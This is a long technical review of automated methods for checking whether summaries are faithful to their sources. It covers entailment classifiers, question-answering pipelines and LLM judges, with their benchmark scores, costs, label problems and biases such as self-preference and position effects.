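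The best model in the paper is small for a language model, at 770 million parameters, and was trained on 14,000 of these examples plus 21,000 ordinary entailment pairs. It gives a single score to each pair of document and summary sentence. Splitting sentences into separate facts first costs two to four times as much and lowered the model's average balanced accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

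*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, now the standard benchmark for checks of this kind. It combines existing collections in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim, usually a single sentence. It has grown from ten collections to 11, with 29,320 test claims. A checker's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracies on the collections. Only four of the collections consist of summaries. AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum contain news summaries, and two collections from TofuEval contain dialogue summaries. Most of the others contain answers to questions.

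*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leaders as of 15 November 2026. The top places belong to "decision models", which, like entailment models, answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, but are much larger than the early checks. GauntletScore, a product of Hobbs and Hinson's company, combines two decision models with a general-purpose language model. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with the averages recalculated so that they all cover the same collections.

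| Check | Date of result | Ten original collections | Four summary collections | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | April 2024 | 67.9 | 63.3 | 51.1 |
| AlignScore | April 2024 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 52.4 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | April 2024 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4 | April 2024 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 66.7 |
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters | November 2026 | 78.4 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
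| GauntletScore | November 2026 | 78.7 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

SummaC and AlignScore are close to chance on AggreFact-CNN. This benchmark keeps only summaries from the stronger systems in the original collection, and *MiniCheck* applied the same cut-off to every collection rather than choosing one for each. Both choices made the task harder than in SummaC's own tests. The trained version of SummaC averaged 62.1% in *MiniCheck*, less than the simple version, which it had beaten in 2021.

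MiniCheck has lost the overall lead several times. Bespoke Labs, an AI company, trained a 7-billion-parameter version that scored 77.4% across all 11 collections. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) reached 78.1% in *ThinknCheck* with a 1-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. However, they trained it on the benchmark's development data, so its 0.7-point lead may partly reflect familiarity with those collections. GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max both scored 79.5% across all 11 collections, with a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5% for GauntletScore.

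Progress has been slower on summaries than on the benchmark as a whole. From MiniCheck to nimble-v4-max, the average rose by 3.7 points on the ten original collections but by 1.7 points on the four with summaries. On AggreFact-CNN, the six single models with the highest overall averages score between 63.9% and 67.8%, all below MiniCheck, a small model from 2024.

Faulty labels may explain part of this. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed a sample of 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 collections in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. AggreFact-CNN was among the worst. Of its 94 sampled items, 47 were labelled "unsupported" before the review and 21 after it. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models. The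 reviewers read a model's reasoning for each disputed item, which may have persuaded them, as may also have happened in the relabelling by Atasoy and colleagues. Still, differences of a point or two on this benchmark are weak evidence that one check is better than another.

When errors are rare, even the leading models would flag far more claims than are actually unsupported. The two decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, detected about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. If 2% of claims were unsupported, a check with those rates would flag about 12% of all claims.

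### High scores for the wrong reason

In the warehouse example, sentence 3 scored well because its words matched. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini found the same pattern in real summaries of government reports and scientific papers. For sentences that people had labelled unfaithful, they compared the entailment score with the share of the sentence's two-word sequences that also appeared in the selected source passage. Sentences with little overlap mostly scored low, as unfaithful sentences should, but many with high overlap scored close to 1. INFUSE gave a score near 1 to a summary sentence stating that a former Guantanamo Bay detainee "has been released from Kuwait". According to the source, he had been released from Guantanamo and faced at least a year in a rehabilitation centre in Kuwait.

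When the researchers lengthened the source passage from one sentence to ten, the average score of the unfaithful sentences rose, even though each added sentence was less relevant than the one before. A longer passage gives the model more chances to find matching words. This is a problem for the checks developed after SummaC, because checks need longer passages to recognise facts spread over several sentences.

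Models can learn to rely on word overlap because sentences that stay close to the source's wording are mostly faithful, so overlap agrees with most human labels. But it fails on errors that change one or two decisive words, such as replacing "are investigating whether" with "said". In one experiment, Rao and colleagues trained their model by rewarding correct verdicts, and it increasingly answered "yes" when a claim reused the document's phrases. The 1-billion-parameter ThinknCheck, trained on written-out reasoning instead, still made slightly more errors on LLM-AggreFact from relying on word overlap than from failing to combine evidence.

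Small changes in a claim's form can affect its score too much or too little. In examples from Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, AlignScore gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Its score for a correct claim about the height of the Blue Ridge Mountains fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when "2,000 ft" became "2000 ft". A benchmark average does not show how often such cases occur in a given set of summaries, so researchers also test checks on deliberately altered texts.

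### What these checks still offer

Researchers continue to use the older checks. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), which presents a method for writing biomedical abstracts, uses SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck to evaluate the abstracts. Low cost is one reason to use these checks. In 2024, checking about 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. In tests by Laban and colleagues, SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute on one graphics processor. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* notes that using GPT-4 to verify a response sentence by sentence can easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it. A cheap check can cover every summary, and people or a stronger model can then examine a sample.

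A classifier that an auditor has downloaded also gives the same score to the same pair of texts every time, as long as the software and settings stay the same, so its mistakes are stable enough to measure and correct for. A company that hosts a model can change it without notice. A check that writes out its reasoning may not be repeatable even on the auditor's own computer. ThinknCheck, for example, picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same claim can give different verdicts.

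Some of these checks also point to the evidence. The simple version of SummaC identifies the source sentence behind each score, and INFUSE identifies a short list of source sentences. MiniCheck returns only a number. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with 8 billion parameters that explains each verdict. Its training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right answer, but this does not guarantee that they describe how the verdict was reached.

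A pointer to the closest source sentence can be useful even when the score is wrong. SummaC gave sentence 3 of the warehouse summary 0.72, but it matched the sentence with "Police are investigating whether it was started deliberately", and a reader who compares the two will see the error. A pointer helps less with an invented detail, such as a claim that the warehouse stored frozen food, because the best match would be an unrelated sentence.

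## Checks based on questions and answers

An entailment score covers a whole sentence, so it doesn't show which detail is wrong. Checks based on questions and answers compare a summary with its source one detail at a time. If the summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the source. For example, the question "How many firefighters were hurt?" has the answer "two" in both the warehouse summary and the article.

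### The pipeline

A program first picks phrases from the summary to serve as expected answers, usually names, dates and other noun phrases. For each phrase, a question-writing model reads the summary and produces a question that the phrase answers. An answering model then looks for the answer in the source, and in most versions it can also return "unanswerable". Finally, the program compares each answer with the expected one and averages the results:

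score = (1/n) · Σᵢ sim(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where n is the number of questions, aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, bᵢ is the answer from the source, and sim is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Most versions also discard a question if the answering model can't recover the expected answer from the summary itself, because the question is then probably badly written.

The early checks used an F1 score to measure how similar the source answer was to the expected answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the source answer and the share of the source answer's words that appear in the expected answer. It is 1 if the answers contain the same words and 0 if they have none in common.

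A summary might contain the false sentence "Police said the fire was started deliberately". The question for the expected answer "Police" might be "Who said the fire was started deliberately?" The answering model finds "started deliberately" in a sentence about the police in the article and returns "Police". This matches the expected answer, so the F1 score is 1 and the check misses the error.

The question "What did police say about the fire?" exposes the discrepancy between the summary and the article. The summary's answer is "the fire was started deliberately", and the article's is "whether it was started deliberately". A person would notice the difference, but F1 gives the answers a score of 0.6 because three of the five words in each match. A standard pipeline would also be unlikely to generate this question, because its expected answer is a whole clause rather than one of the sentence's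 only noun phrases, "Police" and "the fire".

### From FEQA to QAFactEval

Earlier question-based methods used fill-in-the-blank tests. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) trained a model to turn a statement with a marked phrase into a full question. They tested their check on single summary sentences, leaving out any copied from the article. Its Pearson correlation with human faithfulness labels was 0.32 for CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.26 for XSum. The entailment model they tried for comparison had correlations of 0.03 and −0.06.

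QAGS, which Wang and colleagues built in the same year, answers each question once from the summary and once from the source, then compares the answers. It uses 20 questions per summary. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, its correlation with human judgments was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from the source as well as from the summary. For the source questions, it estimates how likely the summary is to answer them, giving more weight to those that a trained model rates as important. The final score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the average for questions from the summary and R is the weighted average for questions from the source.

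R measures coverage, so QuestEval penalises a summary for leaving things out. The faithful but incomplete summary "A fire broke out at a warehouse in Leeds" might have a P of 1 and an R of 0.25, and would score 0.40. A fuller summary with a false sentence might have a P of 0.90 and an R of 0.75, and would score 0.82. When Scialom and colleagues tested QuestEval on SummEval, the correlation with human consistency ratings was 0.47 for P alone and 0.42 for the combined score. The combined score had a higher average correlation across all four SummEval qualities (0.34 against 0.28), so it suits someone who wants a single number for overall quality, but not someone measuring faithfulness.

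Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, returned to generating questions from the summary alone. They tested several options for each step and kept the best combination. The resulting check generates long questions that stay close to the summary's wording, uses a model trained on human judgements to compare answers, and gives a score of 0 to any question that can't be answered from the source. On the six collections of the SummaC benchmark, one of them partly relabelled, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment check. Adding SummaC's scores and training the combined check on labelled summaries from each collection raised this to 79.5%.

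The table gives Pearson correlations with human labels on three sets of summaries. The SummEval figure for QAGS comes from Scialom and colleagues, who rebuilt the check, and the other two QAGS figures come from its developers. Fabbri and colleagues ran the other three checks.

| Check | SummEval | QAGS labels, CNN and Daily Mail | QAGS labels, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
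| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| SummaC, simple version | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| QAFactEval | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

By the end of 2021, then, a carefully built question-answering check was at least level with the entailment checks of the time.

### How mistakes build up

Every step can go wrong, and a mistake in one step usually spoils the steps after it. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions by hand. About 94% were well formed, and the answering model behaved correctly on 78%. In 16% of cases, F1 penalised a correct answer for its wording. For example, "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" get an F1 score of only 0.4. If these failures were independent, the share of questions that came through all three steps correctly would be

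0.94 × 0.78 × 0.84 ≈ 0.62.

Suppose a check generates ten questions from a faithful summary, one for each of ten phrases, and each question scores 1 with probability 0.62 and 0 otherwise. The summary's score will average 0.62, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If one of the phrases is false, the average falls by at most 0.06, which is well within the random variation.

Better components make these checks more accurate, but some matter much more than others. When Fabbri and colleagues replaced QAFactEval's question-writing model with a weaker one, balanced accuracy on their development data fell from 77.5% to 67.0%. Using only named entities as expected answers reduced it to 66.4%, and comparing answers by F1 reduced it to 71.7%. Changing the answering model lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues likewise found that better answering models did not raise QAGS's correlation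 with human labels.

Some errors never become the subject of a question. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) used summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. About 26% of those words, many of them verbs and prepositions, were outside the noun phrases and names that QAFactEval picks as expected answers. QAFactEval also discarded the questions for about 30% of the phrases it had picked. If it discards true and false phrases equally often, only about half of the unsupported words (0.74 × 0.70 ≈ 0.52) form part of an expected answer.

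### Finding the wrong words

Developers presented these checks as a way to find errors as well as count them. According to Wang and colleagues, the questions and answers show which words of a summary are inconsistent and why. Kamoi and colleagues tested this claim on three sets of news summaries, using QAFactEval and the part of QuestEval that uses questions about the summary. Their baseline was exact matching, which marks a noun, pronoun, adjective or number as wrong if it does not appear in the article.

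The two question-answering checks predicted the labels of whole summaries clearly better than the simpler methods on one set, about as well on another and worse on the third. They were worse than exact matching at identifying which phrases were wrong on all three sets. This was again measured with an F1 score, here combining the share of flagged phrases that were wrong with the share of wrong phrases that were flagged. Exact matching scored between 0.27 and 0.64, QAFactEval between 0.13 and 0.49, and QuestEval between 0.06 and 0.45. These figures cover only the phrases that both checks had evaluated, which favours the checks.

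The main cause is that questions inherit errors from the summary. One summary said that someone had been collecting matchbox labels for 15 years, but the article mentioned only the labels, not the 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the pipeline generated a question like "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good answering model should return "unanswerable", and the check then marks the correct phrase as wrong. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval passed 93% of correct phrases when the question had inherited no error, but 65% when it contained an invented detail.

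Inherited errors can also cause a check to label a summary correctly but mark the wrong words as the mistake. An accurate answering model would return "unanswerable" for "Who said the fire was started deliberately?", because nobody in the article said so. The check would rightly lower the summary's score but mark "Police" as the mistake.

Kamoi and colleagues then wrote 2,186 questions themselves, in short, medium and long versions, and put them into QAFactEval. None of the three located errors better than the automatic questions. Long questions repeat more of the summary's errors, while short ones can be ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" has several correct answers if the article names several places. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but this requires already knowing where the errors are. The researchers recommend entailment checks instead, and point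 out that answering a question that contains nearly the whole sentence is already a weak form of entailment.

The test sets are small (46, 150 and 150 summaries). Exact matching does well on them partly because so many of the errors are additions, and it can't catch errors made entirely of the article's own words, such as the false sentence about the police. Even so, an auditor should not treat the phrases that the question-answering checks highlight as the location of an error.

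### One model for every step

A single large language model can now pick the phrases, write the questions, answer them and compare the answers. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, had GPT-3.5 generate yes-or-no questions from news summaries and answer them from both the summary and the article, with "unknown" as a third option. Answers in this format are easy to compare, and the questions can be about verbs. For example, "Have police said that the fire was started deliberately?" gets "yes" from the warehouse summary and "no" or "unknown" from the article.

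Gilhuly and Shahzad's score is the share of questions with matching answers. Two "unknown" answers count as a match, so a question that neither the article nor the summary can answer raises the score. They also measure how often the model's answers from the summary agree with an answer key that the model wrote along with the questions. This catches careless slips, but the answers can match the key even when the model has misread the article.

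In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) kept the questions but dropped the separate answering and comparing steps. Their method splits a sentence into very small question-and-answer pairs, and an entailment model or LLM decides whether the source supports each pair. The warehouse sentence might yield "Who said something? Police" and "What did someone say? The fire was started deliberately". Using words like "someone" keeps most of the summary's other details, and therefore most of its other errors, out of each question.

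These pairs helped human annotators agree. On news summaries, their agreement was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.35 for earlier annotators who marked individual words in the collection the summaries came from. When models judged the pairs for news summaries, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 76% and MiniCheck 70%. When Cattan and colleagues turned the pairs into plain statements, the accuracy of another model, Gemma 2 9B, fell by 3 to 6 points across three kinds of text. However, a smaller model did the rewriting, and its mistakes may account for some of the loss. The experiment also compared two ways of wording small claims, so it doesn't show whether splitting a sentence works better than judging it as a whole.

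*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) compared a question-answering pipeline with direct verdicts on plain-language summaries of medical research. The pipeline looks up background explanations in medical reference works, so it partly measures factuality rather than faithfulness. GPT-4o's direct verdicts had an AUC of 99% on both collections tested, while the pipeline had 94% on the first and 96% on the second. You and Guo report that the difference on the first collection is not statistically significant, although the 99% intervals do not overlap. GPT-4o's results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 over five runs, compared with 0.2 or less for the pipeline.

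Both collections were unusually easy for GPT-4o because it had created the unfaithful summaries itself, by altering human-written ones sentence by sentence. It therefore had to detect its own errors, which appeared throughout the summaries. On a third collection, with summaries from seven language models, GPT-4o fell to 76% and the new pipeline to 66%, while QuestEval scored 86%. But that collection had only 33 unfaithful summaries, and the intervals overlap widely.

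The comparison therefore provides no evidence that a pipeline improves on a strong model's direct verdict, though a pipeline can improve on a weaker model's. When asked directly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 83% and 85% on the first two collections, while QAFactEval, which needs no large language model, scored 94% and 96%.

*QFS-Composer* (2026), which concerns summarisation in less-resourced languages, still describes the older checks QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) instead uses questions as part of the instructions to a judge. A language model receives the source, the summary and a fixed list of questions about faithfulness, and scores the summary from 0 to 10 on each, without having to answer questions about the events in the source.

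## Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no extra training to check summaries. An auditor gives it the source, the summary and an instruction such as "Decide whether the article supports everything in this summary", and a program reads the verdict from the reply. Changing the check only takes a new instruction, so many versions exist.

### The main designs

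In the simplest design, the model gives one verdict on the whole summary. The correct verdict on the warehouse summary is "unfaithful". This design takes a single call to the model, and most of the computation goes into reading the source. Many prompts also instruct the model to reason step by step before it answers, which makes the reply longer but lets the model compare particular sentences with the article. A bare verdict doesn't show whether it was based on the false sentence about the police or on the borderline word "hurt".

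A claim-by-claim judge first splits the summary into claims, then checks them. The warehouse summary might yield six claims, four of them from its first sentence. Splitting it takes one call and checking the claims takes up to six, though some prompts have the judge check the whole list at once. The judge is less likely to miss an error in a long summary, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, it will flag 11% of faithful summaries with six claims.

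Splitting summaries into claims seems to help weak judges more than strong ones. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares checking claims with judging whole summaries on four collections of labelled summaries. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had an average balanced accuracy of 68% when it checked claims and 59% when it judged whole summaries. GPT-4o had 73% and 77%, respectively. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not account for all of the change. When Si and colleagues split the claims in their test of ten judges and classifiers, no score moved by more than half a point, but most of those claims were single sentences to begin with.

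A judge can also quote the words it objects to and give a reason. For the warehouse summary, it might quote "Police said the fire was started deliberately" and add that the police are still investigating. The longer reply costs a little more but lets a person dismiss a false alarm much faster. In a comparison of 120 pairs of explanations, human reviewers found those from FaithLens, the small model built by Si and colleagues, more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. A larger comparison, with GPT-4.1 as the rater, covered only explanations of correct verdicts, so it doesn't show how convincing a model's explanation can be when its verdict is wrong.

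Some prompts include examples that people have labelled. For the warehouse article, an auditor might add another summary, "Arsonists burned down a Leeds warehouse", with "Arsonists" marked as unsupported and a note that the police have not reached a conclusion. A judge given this note is less likely to miss the same mistake in a new summary. The main drawback is that people have to label summaries of each article.

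As with human annotators, a majority vote among several judges reduces both missed errors and false alarms if the judges make their mistakes independently. In practice, different models often fail on the same summaries, so the gain is smaller. Using three judges also costs about three times as much as using one.

In a debate, one model argues that the summary is faithful, another argues that it is not, and a third decides. This takes at least three calls, and more if the models answer each other. A debate can bring up a passage that a single judge overlooked, but it can't settle a borderline case such as "Two firefighters were hurt", and a skilful argument for the wrong side may win. Min and colleagues used debating models only to help human annotators, so the accuracy of their labels doesn't show that models would do as well without people.

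### FaithBench and its difficult summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges and classifiers on summaries by ten language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked every suspect span, gave a reason and chose one of three labels. "Unwanted" spans contradict the article or add something that is neither supported nor true. "Benign" spans add something that is not in the article but is true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept. "Questionable" spans are ones that different people would classify differently. Each summary received the label of its worst span.

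Two or three people labelled each summary, first alone and then after discussion. First-round agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it was 0.75 for the two clear categories, faithful and unwanted, but 0.58 when questionable summaries counted as a separate category. Even specialists apparently miss errors on a first reading.

The 12 automated checks performed close to chance, with balanced accuracy ranging from 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 58% for GPT-4 Turbo.

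These figures do not measure accuracy on ordinary summaries. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, and kept only articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven summaries out of ten, so that annotators would not spend time on obvious cases. This selection pushes accuracy towards 50%. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%, however good they are on other summaries. Some source passages were also designed to mislead, combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

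However, detectors that weren't used to select the summaries did not do much better. Three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. The summaries in FaithBench are therefore hard for automated checks in general, but we can't tell from FaithBench how common such summaries are in everyday use.

### From HHEM to FaithJudge

The articles and summaries in FaithBench came from Vectara's leaderboard. For the original leaderboard, each model summarised about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. Vectara detects hallucinations with a trained classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When Vectara upgraded the classifier in 2024, it announced in *HHEM 2.1* that the new version was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations.

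Later tests by a team that included Vectara's own researchers were less favourable. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the open version of HHEM 2.1 averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy when it judged whole summaries, compared with about 77% for GPT-4o. It scored 52.6% on FaithBench, where it was at a disadvantage because it was one of the five detectors used to select the articles. Its FaithBench score rose to 66.7% when another model first split the summaries into claims.

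The team responded with FaithJudge, a prompt with labelled examples. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article. The judge receives nine of them, with the annotators' marked spans and labels, and assesses the tenth. The table shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench in per cent, excluding the benign and questionable summaries. The middle column gives the better result of two prompts without labelled examples.

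| Judge | Whole summary, no examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 53.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 58.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 68.8 | 84.0 |

Every judge except the small Llama model improved by at least 10 points. The gain was smaller on summaries from RAGTruth, which were not selected for disagreement between detectors. On these, o3-mini improved from 80.3% to 84.9%.

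With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of FaithBench's 396 clearly unfaithful summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13%). It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. The benign summaries are unfaithful too if the source must support everything in a summary. FaithJudge may have passed most of them because the added details were true and matched the model's background knowledge. When the benign and questionable summaries counted as unfaithful, balanced accuracy was 77.6% on a slightly smaller set of articles.

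A poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows how fine the judge's distinctions can be. An article about a chemical plant in China calls paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic". A summary by the model Grok 3 calls it "carcinogenic", and FaithJudge flagged the missing "reportedly". The poster's justification is that there is too little evidence that paraxylene causes cancer, but this concerns factuality, not faithfulness. FaithJudge also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen". The article says that it was "slated for Xiamen" before protests led the local government to "relocate the factory", so a reasonable annotator might have accepted the statement.

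FaithJudge also changed the ranking of the summarising models. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently from a ranking based on all the human labels, while FaithJudge ordered six differently. The comparison favours FaithJudge because it judged the same summaries as the annotators, whereas the leaderboard's ranking drew on a much larger set of articles. Bao and colleagues had earlier used a smaller version of FaithBench and found that the leaderboard generally agreed with the human ranking. Their figures show only six reversed pairs, even if benign additions count as errors. The two studies used different rules for combining the annotators' labels, and the leaderboard may have changed between them. Rankings of similar models are evidently sensitive to such differences.

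FaithJudge can only judge a summary if people have already labelled other summaries of the same article. This suits a leaderboard that gives the same articles to each new model, but a news service that summarises today's articles has no labelled examples to put in the prompt. The examples also come from older models, so they may not include the kinds of mistakes a newer model makes.

### The present leaderboard

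In late 2025 Vectara launched a new version of its main leaderboard, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. The articles cover law, medicine, finance and other fields, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. Vectara still scores the summaries with a commercial version of HHEM, not FaithJudge. A likely reason is the cost of labels. Labelling nine summaries for each article would mean labelling almost 70,000 summaries, which would cost more than $1 million at the roughly $15 per summary spent on *UniSumEval*.

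Published hallucination rates rose sharply when Vectara launched the new version of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*. In August 2025, the best models on the old version had rates of 0.6% to 1.1%. When the new version launched, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Vectara attributes the increase to longer and harder articles. The best rate in 2025 on FaithJudge's separate leaderboard, which uses articles from FaithBench and RAGTruth and also covers question answering, was 6.3%. Rates from the two Vectara versions and FaithJudge can't be compared with one another, because the articles, the checks and sometimes the tasks are different.

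It is also uncertain how much of the gap between models on the new leaderboard comes from errors in their summaries. If HHEM raises more false alarms on some styles of summary than on others, models that write in those styles will look less faithful than they are. Separating the two effects would require people to label a sample of each model's summaries. The rates also leave out articles that a model declined to summarise, so Vectara publishes the share that each model did summarise. Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in how hallucinations are measured.

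### FACTS Grounding and panels of judges

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark averages the results of a panel of judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a test of whether long responses stay accurate to a document in the prompt. The 1,719 tasks include summarisation, question answering and rewriting. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from three competing companies, because a single judge might favour models from its own family. The judges first decide whether a response properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports it.

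A response can fail by being unfaithful or by not doing what the user asked, so the score doesn't measure faithfulness alone. When Google DeepMind (2024) published the first ranking, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A second version of the benchmark, with improved judges, became part of a wider set of factuality tests in December 2025. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives grounding scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These lower scores don't show that the newer models are less faithful, because the judges also changed.

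A panel of judges can be less accurate than its best member. In FaithJudge's tests on FaithBench, a majority vote of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o scored 80.7%, and adding o3-mini as a fourth voter gave 80.2%, but o3-mini alone scored 84.0%. On RAGTruth summaries, a different panel (o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) scored 88.0%, compared with 84.9% for o3-mini, its best member. Voting is more useful when the judges are about equally good and make different mistakes. FaithJudge uses a single judge to save money.

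### Newer judges against human labels

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens and ten larger models on 12 collections, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful items. Macro-F1 is not comparable with balanced accuracy. The table gives these scores in per cent for some of the models, with an average for the four collections of summaries.

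| Judge | All 12 collections | Four summary collections | Cost of checking 1,200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.1 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 81.5 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 84.6 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 77.5 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 77.9 | $8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 76.8 | 72.4 | $0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 71.4 | $7.30 |

GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model in late 2025. FaithLens's 0.3-point lead over it is well within chance because the collections are small, but GPT-5.2 costs about 150 times as much per item. The table also shows that reasoning before a verdict raised DeepSeek's score by almost 8 points overall and 12 points on summaries. FaithLens learned from explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, and that model scored slightly higher than FaithLens on the summaries.

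These scores are probably higher than an auditor should expect in practice, because Si and colleagues used Seo and colleagues' cleaned version of the collections, which leaves out the kind of ambiguous cases that real summaries include.

### Known biases

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs or those of related models. It could plausibly affect faithfulness checks, because a model that misread "are investigating whether" when writing a summary may misread it again when checking the summary. In a small test in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, three models used the FaithJudge prompt to judge the same set of responses, 511 from each of the three. The table shows the share of responses that each judge flagged.

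| Judge | Responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Responses by o3-mini | Responses by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1% | 5.7% | 14.1% |
| o3-mini | 10.2% | 12.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.9% | 18.4% | 21.5% |

No judge ranked itself first. Gemini ranked o3-mini slightly ahead, o3-mini ranked Gemini ahead, and Llama ranked itself last. Three models are too few to rule out a modest bias toward a judge's own responses. A better test would use human labels to check whether each judge makes different mistakes on its own responses than on other models' responses. The judges differ much more clearly in strictness, with rates of 5.7%, 12.5% and 18.4% for the same o3-mini responses.

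Position bias mainly affects comparisons. A judge choosing the more faithful of two summaries may favour the first or the second, regardless of content. The usual remedy is to repeat the comparison with the order reversed and count a preference only if both runs agree, which doubles the computation. Judging one summary at a time avoids this problem, but order within the prompt can still matter. The verdict might depend on where the key passage appears in a long source, or on the order of FaithJudge's nine examples. An auditor can test for such effects by shuffling the examples, or the articles in a multi-document source, and counting how many verdicts change.

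The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. On meeting summaries from TofuEval, the larger Qwen 2.5 had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% with a prompt from FACTS Grounding and 83.4% with an older prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. On FaithBench, Llama 3.3 did better with the FACTS Grounding prompt (66.6% against 58.8%). Since neither prompt was better for every model and collection, a published accuracy applies only to the combination of model, prompt and type of summary tested.

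### When the judge changes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it with a new version under the same name. If that model is the judge, its detection and false alarm rates may change even though the prompt has not. Suppose a summarising model always makes errors in 2% of its summaries, and the judge detects 70% of them. If an update to the judge raises its false alarm rate from 5% to 8%, the share of summaries it flags rises from 6.3% to 9.2%. The summarising model appears to have become much worse, although its summaries are as good as before. An update to the judge can also hide a real decline in the summaries.

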